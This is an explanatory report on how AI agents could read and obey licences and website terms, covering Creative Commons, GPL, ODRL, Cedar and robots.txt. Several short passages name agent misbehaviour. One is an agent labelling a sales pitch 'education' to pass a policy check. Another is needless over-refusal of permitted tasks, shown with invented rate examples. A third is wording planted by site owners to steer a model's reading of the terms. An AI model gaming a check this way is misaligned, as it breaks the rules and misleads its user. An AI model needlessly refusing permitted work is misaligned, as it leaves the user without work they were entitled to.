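# AI agents and permissions written as licences and usage terms

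## What a licence or a set of terms asks of an agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to finish a task for a user. A chatbot asked about presentations replies with text, but an agent asked for a presentation produces a file, and may open thirty web pages, save pictures and run other people's code to make it. Much of that material comes with rules about its use, which lawyers and site owners mostly wrote for human readers. Can agents follow such rules reliably? Should the people who write the rules use a formal notation that a program can evaluate, ordinary prose, or both?

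A *licence* is a rights holder's permission to use a work, usually subject to conditions. People need one because copyright law gives the rights holder the exclusive right to do things such as copy and distribute the work. *Usage terms* are the rules that a website, service or project sets for its users, such as terms of service or a software project's contribution rules. Unlike a licence, which applies to a work wherever copies of it end up, they govern what people do when using that website, service or project.

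When an agent breaks a rule, a person or a company bears the consequences. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The providers let users keep or own the output but make them responsible for its correctness and legality. For instance, GitHub's terms for its Copilot assistant make the user responsible for ensuring that a suggestion doesn't infringe anyone's rights. Treude argues that these contracts in effect treat whatever an agent does as use by its owner, no matter how little of it the owner saw.

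### Permissions, prohibitions and duties

Licences and usage terms contain three basic kinds of rule. A permission covers what someone may do, a prohibition covers what they may not do, and a duty covers what they must do. Many duties apply only when someone does a particular thing. For example, the Creative Commons licences, a family of ready-made licences for creative work, require people to credit a photographer only if they share the picture.

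Silence means different things in different documents. If a photographer's licence permits only noncommercial copying, it doesn't need to forbid commercial copying, because copyright law already does. If a website's terms don't mention printing a page, visitors can normally assume that the terms leave them free to print it. An agent that applied the same default to both documents would get one of them wrong.

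### Conditions and promises

Two rules with nearly the same wording can have different legal effects. A condition limits the permission, so breaking it can lead to a suit for copyright infringement. Breaking a promise, which American courts call a covenant, does not end the permission, and the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

One leading case, the Ninth Circuit's *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), concerned Glider, a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft in its user's place. Blizzard's terms forbade bots and any outside software that "intercepts, 'mines,' or otherwise collects information" from the game. The court held that both bans were promises, since nothing in that part of the terms made the licence depend on obeying them. It also found that a player who ran Glider did not copy or alter the game's software by doing so. The judges borrowed an example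 from an earlier case, in which an owner lets someone make a single copy of a book on the understanding that they will not read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but reading the last ten pages would only break the contract, because copyright does not cover reading. The judges reasoned that if courts decided otherwise, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement.

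The Ninth Circuit noted that contract damages are generally limited to the actual loss. But American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work, and it applies even to people who never agreed to any contract.

Two years earlier, another federal appeals court had found that an open-source licence contained conditions. According to the case summary in Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v Katzer*, the defendant had built the plaintiff's code into commercial software without complying with its licence, and the lower court had found no infringement because the licence was so broad. The appeals court disagreed, partly because of the licence's wording. Stanford CIS (2008), the university's Center for Internet and Society, points to the phrase "provided that", which introduced each condition. It also mattered that a licensor who charges nothing may still have an economic interest in the terms,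 such as drawing traffic to a project's website.

An agent can ignore all this if it keeps every rule, but not if it has to warn its user how serious a breach would be. In that case, it has to notice even short phrases such as "provided that".

### One slide deck, three sources

Suppose a consultant asks an agent for a slide deck to win a paying client. The agent finds a photograph under the Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial 4.0 licence, a chart on a website whose terms forbid automated access, and a charting program under a copyleft licence.

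Before using the photograph, the agent has to establish which licence applies, who took the picture and what the deck is for. The licence text, published in the SPDX licence register as *Creative Commons Attribution Non Commercial 4.0 International*, defines NonCommercial as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". A sales pitch fails that test. Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation* explains that the test depends on how the work is used, not on who uses it, so the same consultant could put the photograph in a deck for a free neighbourhood talk. The limit also applies to a work inside a larger collection, so it makes no difference that the picture fills only one slide out of forty.

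So the agent should pick another picture, or suggest that the consultant ask the photographer for commercial permission, which the photographer is still free to sell under the licence. The agent could also provide only a link to the photograph, because linking needs no permission under copyright. To use the picture in the neighbourhood talk, the agent would have to keep the creator's name and the notices that came with the picture, link to the source and the licence where practicable, and mention any changes. Even then, the licence does not cover the privacy or publicity rights of a person in the picture.

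The ban covers the agent's visit, so it applies before the agent has seen the chart. The terms usually sit on another page of the same site, and the agent may have to visit to learn that it should not have. Once it knows, it can ask the consultant to open the page in person, look for a data service that the site offers to programs, or find the figures elsewhere. Copying the chart into the deck is a separate act with its own copyright question. If a court reasoned as the Ninth Circuit did, the visit might breach a promise while the copy infringed copyright, but that case involved game software and Delaware contract law, so its reasoning may not apply here.

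The program's code is licensed under version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which CERN's *O2 License Information* reproduces in full. The GPL is a copyleft licence, so anyone who passes on a work based on the program must do so under the same licence. An agent can easily be too cautious here. Anyone may run the unmodified program for any purpose, and the licence covers the program's output only if the output contains enough of the program to count as a covered work. An agent that runs the program to draw a graph and pastes the graph into the deck normally has no obligations under the licence. The GPL also lets a distributor charge any price for a copy.

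Duties begin when someone else receives a copy of the code. If the deck contains the program, for example as an interactive slide, and the consultant emails the file to the client, the consultant must include the licence text and notices, provide the source code, and mark any changes with a date. The other thirty-nine slides probably don't fall under the GPL, because the licence exempts separate and independent works that merely share a file or disk with the program. But that boundary is a legal question. Moglen and Choudhary (2014), in *Software Freedom Law Center Guide to GPL Compliance*, point out that copyright law applies to "works", which are not a unit of programming, and that the technical method of joining two pieces of code does not settle whether they form one work. Both lawyers advised the GPL's publisher, so their guide is an expert reading from the publisher's side.

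If the agent puts the photograph inside the interactive slide, so that picture and code form a single program, the GPL requires that every recipient be free to sell the whole program. The photographer's licence does not grant that freedom. According to Moglen and Choudhary, someone who cannot pass on all the GPL's freedoms cannot distribute the program at all, so the agent could read both licences correctly and still produce a file that nobody may lawfully distribute.

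### Six steps that can fail

The example breaks down into six steps. The agent has to find the terms, read them, decide whether they cover this act, and combine them with any other terms that apply. It then has to obey them even if the user wants something else ("just use the photo, nobody will notice"). Finally, somebody has to be able to show that the agent complied.

That last step is useful because a consultant with no record of where the pictures came from would struggle to fix a breach in time. Rights under the photograph's licence end automatically on a breach, but they return if the user fixes the breach within 30 days of discovering it. The GPL has a similar grace period for a first violation, starting when the owner gives notice.

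Some of these failures begin with how people publish terms. Terms that avoid such failures are usually called "machine-readable", and *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression* (Vaughan, 2026) splits that label into five properties. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that the Internet Engineering Task Force hosts without endorsing. Vaughan works at the Common Crawl Foundation, which collects web pages on a huge scale, and uses "agent" more broadly than this report does, to include simple web crawlers.

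- **Parseable:** every program that follows the format recovers the same structure. The test is a grammar that can declare a file valid or invalid. Terms of service pasted into a data file fail, because only the wrapper has a grammar.
- **Interpretable:** each element has a meaning fixed in a shared, identified vocabulary. A field that a site owner has named "may_train" fails, since its meaning is whatever the reader guesses.
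- **Discoverable:** a program can find the terms from the address of the work and a general method. A robots.txt file, in which a website tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch, always sits at the same address and passes. A terms page that only a footer link leads to fails.
- **Actionable:** the terms settle the act that the program is about to perform, without a human. A ban on AI training settles training and leaves search indexing open. "Use must be fair" settles nothing for anyone, because no program can check fairness.
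- **Verifiable:** a program can confirm that the terms come from someone entitled to set them and that nobody has altered them.

Parseability and interpretability are properties of the text itself, while the other three depend on where the text is placed and who is asking. An earlier version of the draft arranged the five properties as a ladder. The current version drops the ladder and sets no minimum standard. This is sensible because no deployed system has all five properties, and a crawler's operator could otherwise ignore any notice that lacked one.

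Applied to the slide deck, the tests give patchy results.

| Property | Step it helps | Photograph | Chart | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discoverable | Finding the terms | Yes, if the page carries a licence tag | No, if only a footer link leads there | Usually, in a file beside the code |
| Parseable | Reading them | The tag, yes | No, plain prose | A standard licence name, yes |
| Interpretable | Reading them | Yes, the tag identifies one known licence | No | The name, yes; the clauses behind it, no |
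| Actionable | Deciding whether they cover the act | Not alone: a program cannot check a "primary" purpose | Clear to a person, open for a program | For running it, yes; for merging it with other code, often not |
| Verifiable | Trusting what it found | No, anyone can repost a picture with a false tag | Weakly, through control of the website | Weakly, through control of the project's page |

None of the five tests covers combining terms, obeying them or proving compliance. Even verifiability concerns only where the terms came from. A publisher could satisfy all five, and the agent could still give in when the consultant insists on the photograph.

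### Formal rules, prose or a mixture

The best argument for formal rules is that every program gets the same answer from them and anyone can check it. ODRL, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard language for permissions, prohibitions and duties, is the most developed example. Vaughan rejects letting a language model read the prose instead, because its answer may be wrong but sound confident, and checking it requires the human reading that the model was supposed to save. A site owner could also plant wording that steers the model towards a reading the text does not support. This case rests partly on scale, because a crawler faces billions of pages and nobody can interpret the terms for each. An agent that needs three items for one deck has time to read their terms, but it could still misread them or be manipulated.

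Terms written in prose can cover cases their writers did not foresee. Creative Commons considers an exhaustive list of permitted and forbidden activities impossible and ill-advised, so it defines NonCommercial by a principle that can cover business models nobody has invented yet. It concedes some grey areas but reports few actual conflicts between licensors and users over the term's meaning.

A mixture of machine-readable terms and prose lets a program handle the routine part and leaves the rest to the prose. Creative Commons licences already use this approach. A web address identifies the licence and leads to a defined set of permissions, requirements and prohibitions, backed by a full legal text. Vaughan rates this the most widely deployed of the systems in the draft's survey. The survey's main warning about mixtures is that a website's licence tag may point to either a standard licence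 or a page of the publisher's own prose, and a program can't tell which from the tag.

### What "reliably" means

A reliable agent commits few violations and makes few needless refusals. Measuring reliability takes two rates, because an agent that refused every task would avoid every violation but be useless. The *compliance rate* is the share of cases with an applicable rule in which the agent follows that rule. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of permitted cases in which the agent declines to act.

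In an invented set of 100 tasks, a rule forbids what the user asked for in 30, and everything is allowed in the other 70. An agent that always refuses has compliance and over-refusal rates of 100 per cent, while one that never looks at terms scores zero on both. An agent that respects 27 of the 30 prohibitions and refuses 7 of the 70 permitted tasks has a compliance rate of 90 per cent and an over-refusal rate of 10 per cent. It errs on 10 per cent of each kind of task, but its user meets seven needless refusals and only three violations because permitted tasks are more common.

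An agent working on the slide deck could refuse needlessly in many ways, such as by declining to run a GPL program for a business or to link to a noncommercial photograph from a sales page. Errors are harder to count when a licence also imposes duties. If the consultant wants the photograph for the free neighbourhood talk, leaving it out is a needless refusal, and using it without credit is a violation. The agent should include the photograph with a credit line under it.

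## Formal languages for permissions

The main formal language for permissions over content and data is the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL). W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) sets out its concepts, and W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* (2018) lists the terms for them. Software companies use other languages, such as Cedar and Rego, to decide who may open which file. That is an easier problem, and Cedar's developers have solved it far more rigorously than ODRL's developers have solved theirs.

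### The parts of an ODRL policy

An ODRL *policy* is a group of one or more rules, each a permission, a prohibition or a duty. A rule links an *action*, such as printing, to an *asset*, such as a photograph, and often to *parties*. The assigner issues the rule and the assignee receives it.

Actions form a hierarchy with "use" and "transfer" (of ownership) at the top. Printing is a kind of use, so a permission or prohibition that covers use also covers printing.

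A *constraint* is a comparison, such as a requirement that the date be earlier than 1 January 2018. It can limit a whole rule, or it can narrow an action or a group of assets or parties. ODRL calls the second kind a refinement. For example, in a permission to print at no more than 1,200 dots per inch, the resolution limit is a refinement of the action of printing.

A duty can stand alone or attach to another rule. A duty attached to a permission is a precondition, so a listener might have to pay five euros before playing a song. A *remedy* is a duty that attaches to a prohibition and applies once someone breaks it. In one of W3C's examples, a company that indexes a dataset despite a ban must anonymise the data. A *consequence* attaches to another duty and applies if nobody performs that duty. In W3C's example, someone who distributes data without crediting the source must accept tracking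 and must still credit the source.

The remedy and consequence fields can only add duties. The main sanction in the Creative Commons licence on the consultant's photograph is that the user's rights end, which is not a duty, so neither field can express it.

### The photograph's licence as a policy

A short ODRL version of that licence could look like this, without the header and with web addresses shortened to names that start with "ex:".

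```
{
  "@type": "Set",
  "uid": "ex:photo-licence",
  "profile": "ex:photo-terms",
  "permission": [{
    "assigner": "ex:photographer",
    "target": "ex:photo",
    "action": "distribute",
    "constraint": [{
      "leftOperand": "purpose",
      "operator": "eq",
      "rightOperand": { "@id": "ex:NonCommercial" }
    }],
    "duty": [{
      "action": "attribute",
      "attributedParty": "ex:photographer"
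    }]
  }]
}
```

Under this policy, anyone may pass the picture on for a noncommercial purpose after crediting the photographer. A full version would also need to permit copying and require users to keep the picture's notices, link to the licence and mention changes. The "profile" line names the extra vocabulary the policy uses. A program that does not recognise the profile must stop processing the policy, which is safer than guessing.

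Even choosing an ODRL policy type for a public licence is awkward. The "Agreement" type grants rights but has to name an assignee, and a public licence is open to everyone. The "Set" type needs no assignee, but according to the ODRL Vocabulary it grants no privileges to anyone. *ODRL Formal Semantics*, a draft by W3C's ODRL Community Group, still uses Sets in its examples and treats a permission without an assignee as open to all.

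The draft describes an evaluator, a program that takes a policy, a request and a description of the state of the world, including what people have already done. The evaluator checks whether the request matches the rule's action and asset, whether the constraints hold, and whether someone has fulfilled the duties. Suppose the consultant wants to send the photograph to the client in the sales deck, and then to the audience of the free neighbourhood talk.

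| Check | Sales deck | Free talk, no credit yet | Free talk, credit recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and asset match | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose is ex:NonCommercial | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to credit fulfilled | Makes no difference | No | Yes |
| Permission active | No | No | Yes |
| Answer | Deny | Deny | Permit |

The evaluator only compares labels. Whoever wrote the request had already decided that the pitch was commercial and the talk was not.

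### When rules conflict

An author could also write the licence as two rules, one that permits "use" and one that prohibits "commercial use". The Vocabulary lists commercial use as a kind of use, so the two rules conflict over the sales deck. A property called "conflict" determines how this is resolved.

| Setting | Meaning | Sales deck | Free talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| perm | Permission wins | Permitted | Permitted |
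| prohibit | Prohibition wins | Prohibited | Permitted |
| invalid | Conflicting rules void the policy | No valid policy | No valid policy |
| left out | Same as "invalid" | No valid policy | No valid policy |

Only the setting "prohibit" gives the same result as the photographer's licence. If an author writes two sensible rules but forgets the setting, the whole policy is void, even for the free talk, which neither rule forbids. A merged policy is also void if one of the original policies is set to "perm", the other is set to "prohibit", and their rules conflict.

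Copyright still protects the photograph when the policy is void, so an agent without a valid licence should normally not use it.

In the Vocabulary, W3C misspelt the identifier for commercial use as "CommericalUse", so a program that compares identifiers letter by letter would not match it to the correct spelling.

### Why two evaluators can disagree

ODRL 2.2 has been a W3C standard since February 2018, but it has no formal semantics that defines mathematically when an action complies with a policy. It explains its terms in English, and two programs can follow that English faithfully and return different answers. In *Towards a Formal Semantics of the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL 2.2)*, Bonatti, Fornara and Harth (2025) formally defined the main features and recorded where they had to choose between readings.

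For instance, ODRL does not specify whether someone must fulfil a duty once or before every use. Both are common. People register with a website once, for example, but pay for each film. The three researchers chose "once", which would let a consultant who credits the photographer at a talk in March hand out uncredited copies in April. The real licence does not allow this, but ODRL gives the photographer no way to rule it out.

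ODRL also does not specify whether a duty that names several people requires them to act together, requires each to act separately, or requires only one of them to act. If a duty must be fulfilled before the permission applies, a rule such as "you may collect this data but must delete it within a month" makes no sense, because the data cannot be deleted before it is collected. The rule could instead mean that the person only has to agree to the duty beforehand, but ODRL does not define what agreeing involves.

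ODRL also has no setting for whether actions that a policy doesn't mention are allowed. Bonatti and colleagues provisionally treat them as forbidden and recommend adding a property that lets the policy's author decide. Policy authors need that choice because documents differ in whether they allow actions they don't mention.

Their definitions differ from the standard in one place. The formula for complying with a policy treats "invalid" like "prohibit", so it would permit the free talk under the two-rule policy, which is void under the standard.

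The Community Group's draft fills some of these gaps by adding an optional input for unmentioned actions and giving worked examples with the expected answers. But it conflicts with the earlier definitions. In one example, a song costs five euros to play and the duty to pay applies only on Sundays. Under the draft, someone who has paid nothing may play the song on a Tuesday, because the duty is inactive that day. Bonatti and colleagues followed the literal wording of the standard, under which a duty is fulfilled only if its constraints hold and someone has performed it. By their definition, the Tuesday listener has not fulfilled the duty and may not play the song. The results also differ for a listener who pays on a Wednesday and plays the song on a Sunday. The draft permits this, but Bonatti and colleagues' definition does not, because the payment was not made on a Sunday. The draft's reading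 is more natural, and Bonatti and colleagues acknowledge that some of the standard's own examples seem to rely on it.

The draft is unfinished. The section on the evaluator's output, for example, still consists of a note that someone has to write it.

### Proposals for ODRL 3.0 and for AI

A group at Ghent University tested ODRL on an invented music distributor and its artists. In *Towards ODRL 3.0*, Termont, Slabbinck and colleagues (2026) object that the draft semantics describes the states an evaluator can be in but gives no algorithm for reaching them. They also found problems in the 2018 model.

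One of their cases is a band that wants to stop people downloading its songs in the United States. ODRL has a "spatial" operand for places, which the rule's writer can attach to the download, the user or the whole rule. If it is attached to the download, it could refer to where the device is, where the server is or where the internet provider is registered. If it is attached to the user, it could refer to their citizenship or to their location, either when the download starts or throughout it. All these readings are possible because the Vocabulary defines the operand only as a named geographical area with defined borders.

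ODRL applies a rule about a collection to each item in it, so an author cannot write a rule about an album without it also applying to each track. A photographer who allows people to republish single pictures but not the whole set could not express this by targeting the set. ODRL also cannot prohibit a combination of actions. The distributor wanted to let artists remix or cover a recording but stop them from doing both, and ODRL turns that into two separate bans.

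In a May 2026 workshop paper, Termont and colleagues propose that every operand have a structured description of what it refers to and where its value comes from. They also propose attaching all constraints to the action and basing every kind of evaluation on a single algorithm for comparing policies, but ODRL 2.2 is still the standard. For now, the most useful part of the Ghent group's work is probably its test suite, because evaluators that pass the same cases at least give the same results on those. The suite had 68 cases when the paper appeared.

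The 2018 terms also include no action for training a model. W3C hosts a draft ODRL profile for AI actions, marked as very early and incomplete. In its example, the owner of a dataset permits AI training for research and development but prohibits "AI augmentation". An agent that copies a chart into a slide deck isn't training on it, so the agent would need to know whether "AI augmentation" covers the copying. The draft, which for now adds a fifth vocabulary for AI uses, compares the four others and finds that they overlap and do not work together.

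### Cedar and Rego

An access control language answers a narrower question: may this user perform this operation on this resource now? Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar for the purpose and released it as open source. A Cedar policy is either a permit or a forbid, with optional conditions. If P is the set of permit policies, F the set of forbid policies and r a request, the decision rule is:

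allow(r) ⇔ (∃ p ∈ P : p matches r) ∧ ¬(∃ f ∈ F : f matches r)

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit matches it and no forbid does. It refuses all other requests, including those that no policy mentions. Cedar therefore settles two questions that ODRL leaves to the author or leaves open: whether a prohibition overrides a permission, and what happens to a request that no policy mentions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out the same rule for a product that controls AI agents.

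A version of the photograph's licence in Cedar is short:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"distribute",
       resource == Photo::"17")
when { context.purpose == "noncommercial" && context.credited };
```

Cedar's developers modelled the language in Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs, and used it to prove seven properties of the model (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). Three of them correspond to the formula: a request is refused if any forbid matches it, a request is refused if no permit matches it, and every allowed request has a matching permit. The other four are that the order of the policies makes no difference, that Cedar can skip irrelevant policies without changing the answer, that evaluation always ends, and that policies which pass Cedar's validator never cause type errors.

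These proofs cover the model, which has 1,673 lines. The engine that companies run has 15,693 lines of Rust, and its developers compare it with the model on millions of random inputs every day. The proofs uncovered four bugs and the testing another 21. Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026), in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, remove the gap between model and running code by generating the code from a verified specification, but their language is much more limited and cannot match wildcards in addresses. They also note that they prove a policy is enforced faithfully, not that it is a good policy. The same is true of Cedar, so neither system's proofs would catch a policy based on a misreading of the licence.

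Cedar can also compare two policies over every possible request. *AutoCedar* (2026), a paper on generating Cedar policies with language models, contrasts this with testing, which covers only a finite list of requests. Cedar translates both policies into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a request that one allows and the other refuses. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, give the example of a to-do list application. A developer rewrites its policies, including a ban on interns creating lists, and the solver finds an intern who can no longer view their existing lists. Such checks took 75 milliseconds on average. AWS also wrote the translator in Lean and proved it correct. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, built a framework for proving further analyses correct, because subtle translation mistakes are hard to catch by testing. Someone who had encoded a licence twice could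 use such a comparison to look for any request on which the two versions differ.

Rego, the other widely used language, is based on Datalog, a language for logical queries over data. It is more general than Cedar and has no built-in rule that a prohibition overrides a permission, so the policy author has to write one. Cutler and colleagues, who developed Cedar, argue that a very expressive language can be slow and impossible to analyse precisely. In their benchmark on three example applications, Cedar was between 43 and 81 times faster than Rego. Speed hardly matters when an agent checks three items for a slide deck, and the ability to analyse a policy is more important.

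Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error, and its current source code offers no other option. This is dangerous for licences. Suppose a company permits its agent to use any picture, but forbids commercial use of pictures whose licence field reads "NC". If a picture has no licence field, the forbid policy causes an error, Cedar skips it, and the agent may use the picture commercially. The validator can catch this if the company has declared the field optional, because it then rejects any policy that reads the field without first checking that it exists. It is safer to permit only pictures with a known, suitable licence, because the same error then leads to a refusal.

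### Controlling access and controlling use

Access control checks a request once, when it is made. Cedar's official guide tells developers to ask "Is this request authorized?" before each operation, and the application then performs the operation or returns an error. This suits the ban on automated visits to the website with the chart, because the ban covers the visit itself.

The photograph's licence controls use, which depends on purpose and on what people do later. Suppose the consultant gives the free talk in March with a credited photograph, and every evaluator permits the use. In April the consultant copies that slide into a sales deck. The file is already on the consultant's laptop, so no program receives a new request and nothing stops the breach.

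Cedar can check the purpose and the credit, as the short policy above does, but it relies on the application to supply both facts correctly. It also has no way to express duties, so it can refuse a request because a credit is missing but cannot require someone to delete a file next month.

Controlling use therefore also requires monitoring, which means checking a record of what people did against the policy. ODRL's draft semantics covers both access control and monitoring. Bonatti and colleagues define the two as consistent if the access controller permits an action exactly when the record, with that action added, complies with the policy. An audit of the same record would then never overturn an earlier decision. But the record contains only what someone logged. An agent can log its own steps while it builds the deck, but it usually can't log what the consultant does with the file afterwards.

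### Terms that need a human judgement

Formal rules handle dates, amounts, image resolutions and named parties well. Other terms in real licences require a judgement before the evaluator can start.

The clearest case is "commercial" use, which the Vocabulary defines circularly as "Exercising rights for commercial purposes". If the consultant hands out business cards at the free talk, somebody has to decide which purpose is primary and choose a label. If the label is "ex:NonCommercial", the evaluator will always permit the use, even if the label is wrong. An agent trying to finish the deck could label the sales pitch "education" and receive a formally correct permission.

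"Adaptation" raises a similar problem. ODRL distinguishes modifying an asset, which leaves it the same asset, from deriving a new one. According to its Vocabulary, whether a change is big enough to create a new asset "is subjective". If the agent crops the photograph and adds a blue tint, one evaluator might receive the request as "modify" and another as "derive", and they can return opposite answers without either making a mistake. This matters little under the photograph's licence, which allows adaptations for noncommercial purposes. But under a Creative Commons NoDerivatives licence, which does not let people share adapted versions, it could determine whether the agent may share the result.

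The same is true of "where practicable" in the photograph's licence and "separate and independent works" in the GPL. An author could turn either into a yes-or-no field, but a person or a language model would still have to fill it in. Better notation does not remove this property of ordinary words, which legal theorists call open texture.

ODRL lets an author mark where a person should decide. Its "reviewPolicy" action is for cases that need human review, and "obtainConsent" can be set as a duty to get approval case by case. The photographer could permit distribution for clearly noncommercial purposes and add a second permission, for any purpose, with a duty to obtain consent first. Under that rule, an agent that was unsure about the business cards would ask the photographer.

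## Signals and terms on websites, and which of them count in law

Site owners mostly address automated visitors through robots.txt, which is far simpler than ODRL. Since 2025, publishers, standards groups and AI companies have proposed several additions to robots.txt. Courts have begun to decide whether such signals, or a site's prose terms, have any legal force.

### What robots.txt can express

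The robots.txt convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) made it a standard in 2022. The file consists of groups. Each group names one or more visitors and lists the paths they may or may not fetch. The website with the consultant's chart might publish these five lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /charts/
Allow: /charts/free/
```

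GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI, may not fetch anything from this site. The asterisk stands for every visitor that has no group of its own. Those visitors may not fetch anything in the charts folder except the free charts, which are allowed because the rule with the longest matching path takes precedence. They may also fetch the rest of the site, since the protocol allows anything that no rule forbids.

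A crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group, which owners may not expect. If the owner changed GPTBot's rule to "Disallow: /blog/", GPTBot could fetch all the charts, even if the asterisk group disallowed them.

Robots.txt has no field for the purpose of a crawl. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports on an October 2026 video in which Google said the standard covers crawling, not what anyone does with the content afterwards. Site owners get around this by writing rules for individual crawlers by name. OpenAI collects training data as GPTBot and runs ChatGPT's search as OAI-SearchBot, so an owner can block one and allow the other. This works only for crawlers the owner has heard of, and only if the company uses a separate name for each purpose.

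An owner also can't use robots.txt to ask for payment, or to let a visitor read a page but not fill in a form or place an order. A proposed companion file, agent-permissions.json, is meant to cover such interactions. Robots.txt can't address agents as a group either. The consultant's agent may drive an ordinary browser and have no name that site owners know, so at best it falls under the asterisk, which covers every crawler not named in the file. An owner who wants to admit search engines but not agents has to write a group of rules for each search engine and ban everyone else.

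### The newer signals

The IETF's AI Preferences working group (AIPREF), which started in early 2025, is drafting a vocabulary of uses and a way to attach preferences about them to web content. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the August version of the vocabulary, defines two uses. AI training means using content to change the learned parameters of a model that generates content. Search means selecting items and sending users to the original location, and it excludes summaries. An owner writes "train-ai=n, search=y" to refuse AI training and allow search.

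Any use the owner does not mention is "unknown", and the draft sets no default for it. If two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies. This is safer than ODRL's default, under which a conflict voids the whole policy.

If an owner writes the preference "Train-AI=n" with capital letters, the line fails to parse and every preference in it becomes unknown, so the owner could easily believe they had opted out when they had not.

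The consultant's agent would learn nothing useful about the chart from the August draft, because copying a chart into a slide deck is neither training nor search. According to a Japanese explainer, AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), the latest version also has a category for AI answers. That category is the most disputed part of the work. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group has nearly settled its definitions of training and search but is still arguing over uses that happen after training. The group first planned to finish in August 2025. Its final call for consensus failed, and the IETF chairs then asked to move the date to August 2026, which has also passed.

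On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI backed a shortcut. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposes writing an ordinary robots.txt group for a visitor that does not exist. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example, which keeps a whole site out of training except for its press kit:

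```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The scheme works because deployed crawlers can already read groups in robots.txt, whereas Google's parser ignores any line it doesn't recognise. The asterisk in `User-agent: *` never matches the new name, so a site owner who has banned all crawlers still hasn't stated a preference about training under this scheme.

Kelley, who works at Anthropic, submitted the proposal as an individual, and it has no formal standing at the IETF. But the four companies have all promised to support it by 2027, and Cooper thinks it may become the usual signal if site owners are persuaded to change their files. She also points out that Google and Microsoft, which run almost the entire web search market, did not back an equivalent for search.

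The companies already differ over what the three lines mean. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, Google will also stop using the pages for "grounding", in which its Gemini models draw on web content to support an answer. A publisher who objects only to training would therefore be excluded from grounding too. Rijo also reports that Microsoft will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027. Owners who rely on those tags will lose their opt-out unless they switch.

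Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a website's owner set out permitted uses, legal terms and a price, not just a yes or no. A group supported mainly by American online publishers and content delivery networks released version 1.0 in December 2025. The owner puts the terms in a separate licence file and points crawlers to it through robots.txt or a header in the server's response. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) explains that the categories of use are nested, with "ai-all" covering any use by AI systems and "ai-train", "ai-input" and "ai-index" below it. An agent that fetches the chart to put it in a slide deck probably falls under "ai-input", so it could learn from RSL whether that use is permitted, which it could not learn from the August AIPREF draft.

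The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) has a narrower purpose, which is to reserve rights over text and data mining under EU law. The PYMNTS news article *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026) uses it, with "tdm-reservation: 1" in its hidden metadata. A second field can point to a policy written in ODRL.

| Signal | Where the owner puts it | What it distinguishes | Status in late 2026 |
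|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | File at the site's root | Visitors' names and paths | IETF standard |
| AIPREF | robots.txt or response header | Training, search and, in the latest version, AI answers | Unfinished draft |
| Training token | Group in robots.txt | Training | Individual draft with four large backers |
| RSL | Licence file | Several AI uses, search and payment | Version 1.0 published |
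| TDMRep | Page, server file or header | Text and data mining | Community group's specification, not a W3C standard |

Every signal in the table depends on whoever controls the website. A photographer who sells through a picture agency can't edit the agency's robots.txt, and a reservation on one site doesn't carry over when somebody reposts the picture on another. Metadata inside the picture file would travel with it, but *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article from the technology lobby group CCIA, objects that people can alter it, that platforms routinely strip it, and that it doesn't reliably show who owns the work. CCIA has an interest in fewer opt-outs, but these are real weaknesses.

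### How far automated visitors obey robots.txt

The AIPREF draft lets recipients ignore the preferences they receive, and compliance with robots.txt has always been voluntary. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues measured how far bots comply by changing the robots.txt file of one busy website at their university every two weeks. The original file restricted bots very little. The second version specified a 30-second delay between requests, using a common rule that is not part of the standard. The third limited most bots to a single folder, and the last banned them from every page. At the university's request, the last two versions exempted eight bots, mostly from search engines.

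The researchers measured compliance with the delay as the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. They measured compliance with the single-folder limit as the share of requests for pages inside that folder or for robots.txt itself. Under the total ban, only requests for robots.txt counted as compliant. The table gives some of the results, weighted by each bot's number of requests.

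| Type of visitor | 30-second delay | One folder only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100% |
| AI data scrapers | 56.0% | 35.2% | 77.1% |
| AI search crawlers | 89.5% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
| Search optimisation crawlers | 64.5% | 83.2% | 63.9% |
| Headless browsers | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |
| Average of all nine types | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

The delay figures overstate compliance, because many bots already waited that long before the rule existed. The bans are a better test, and on average the bots mostly did not obey them.

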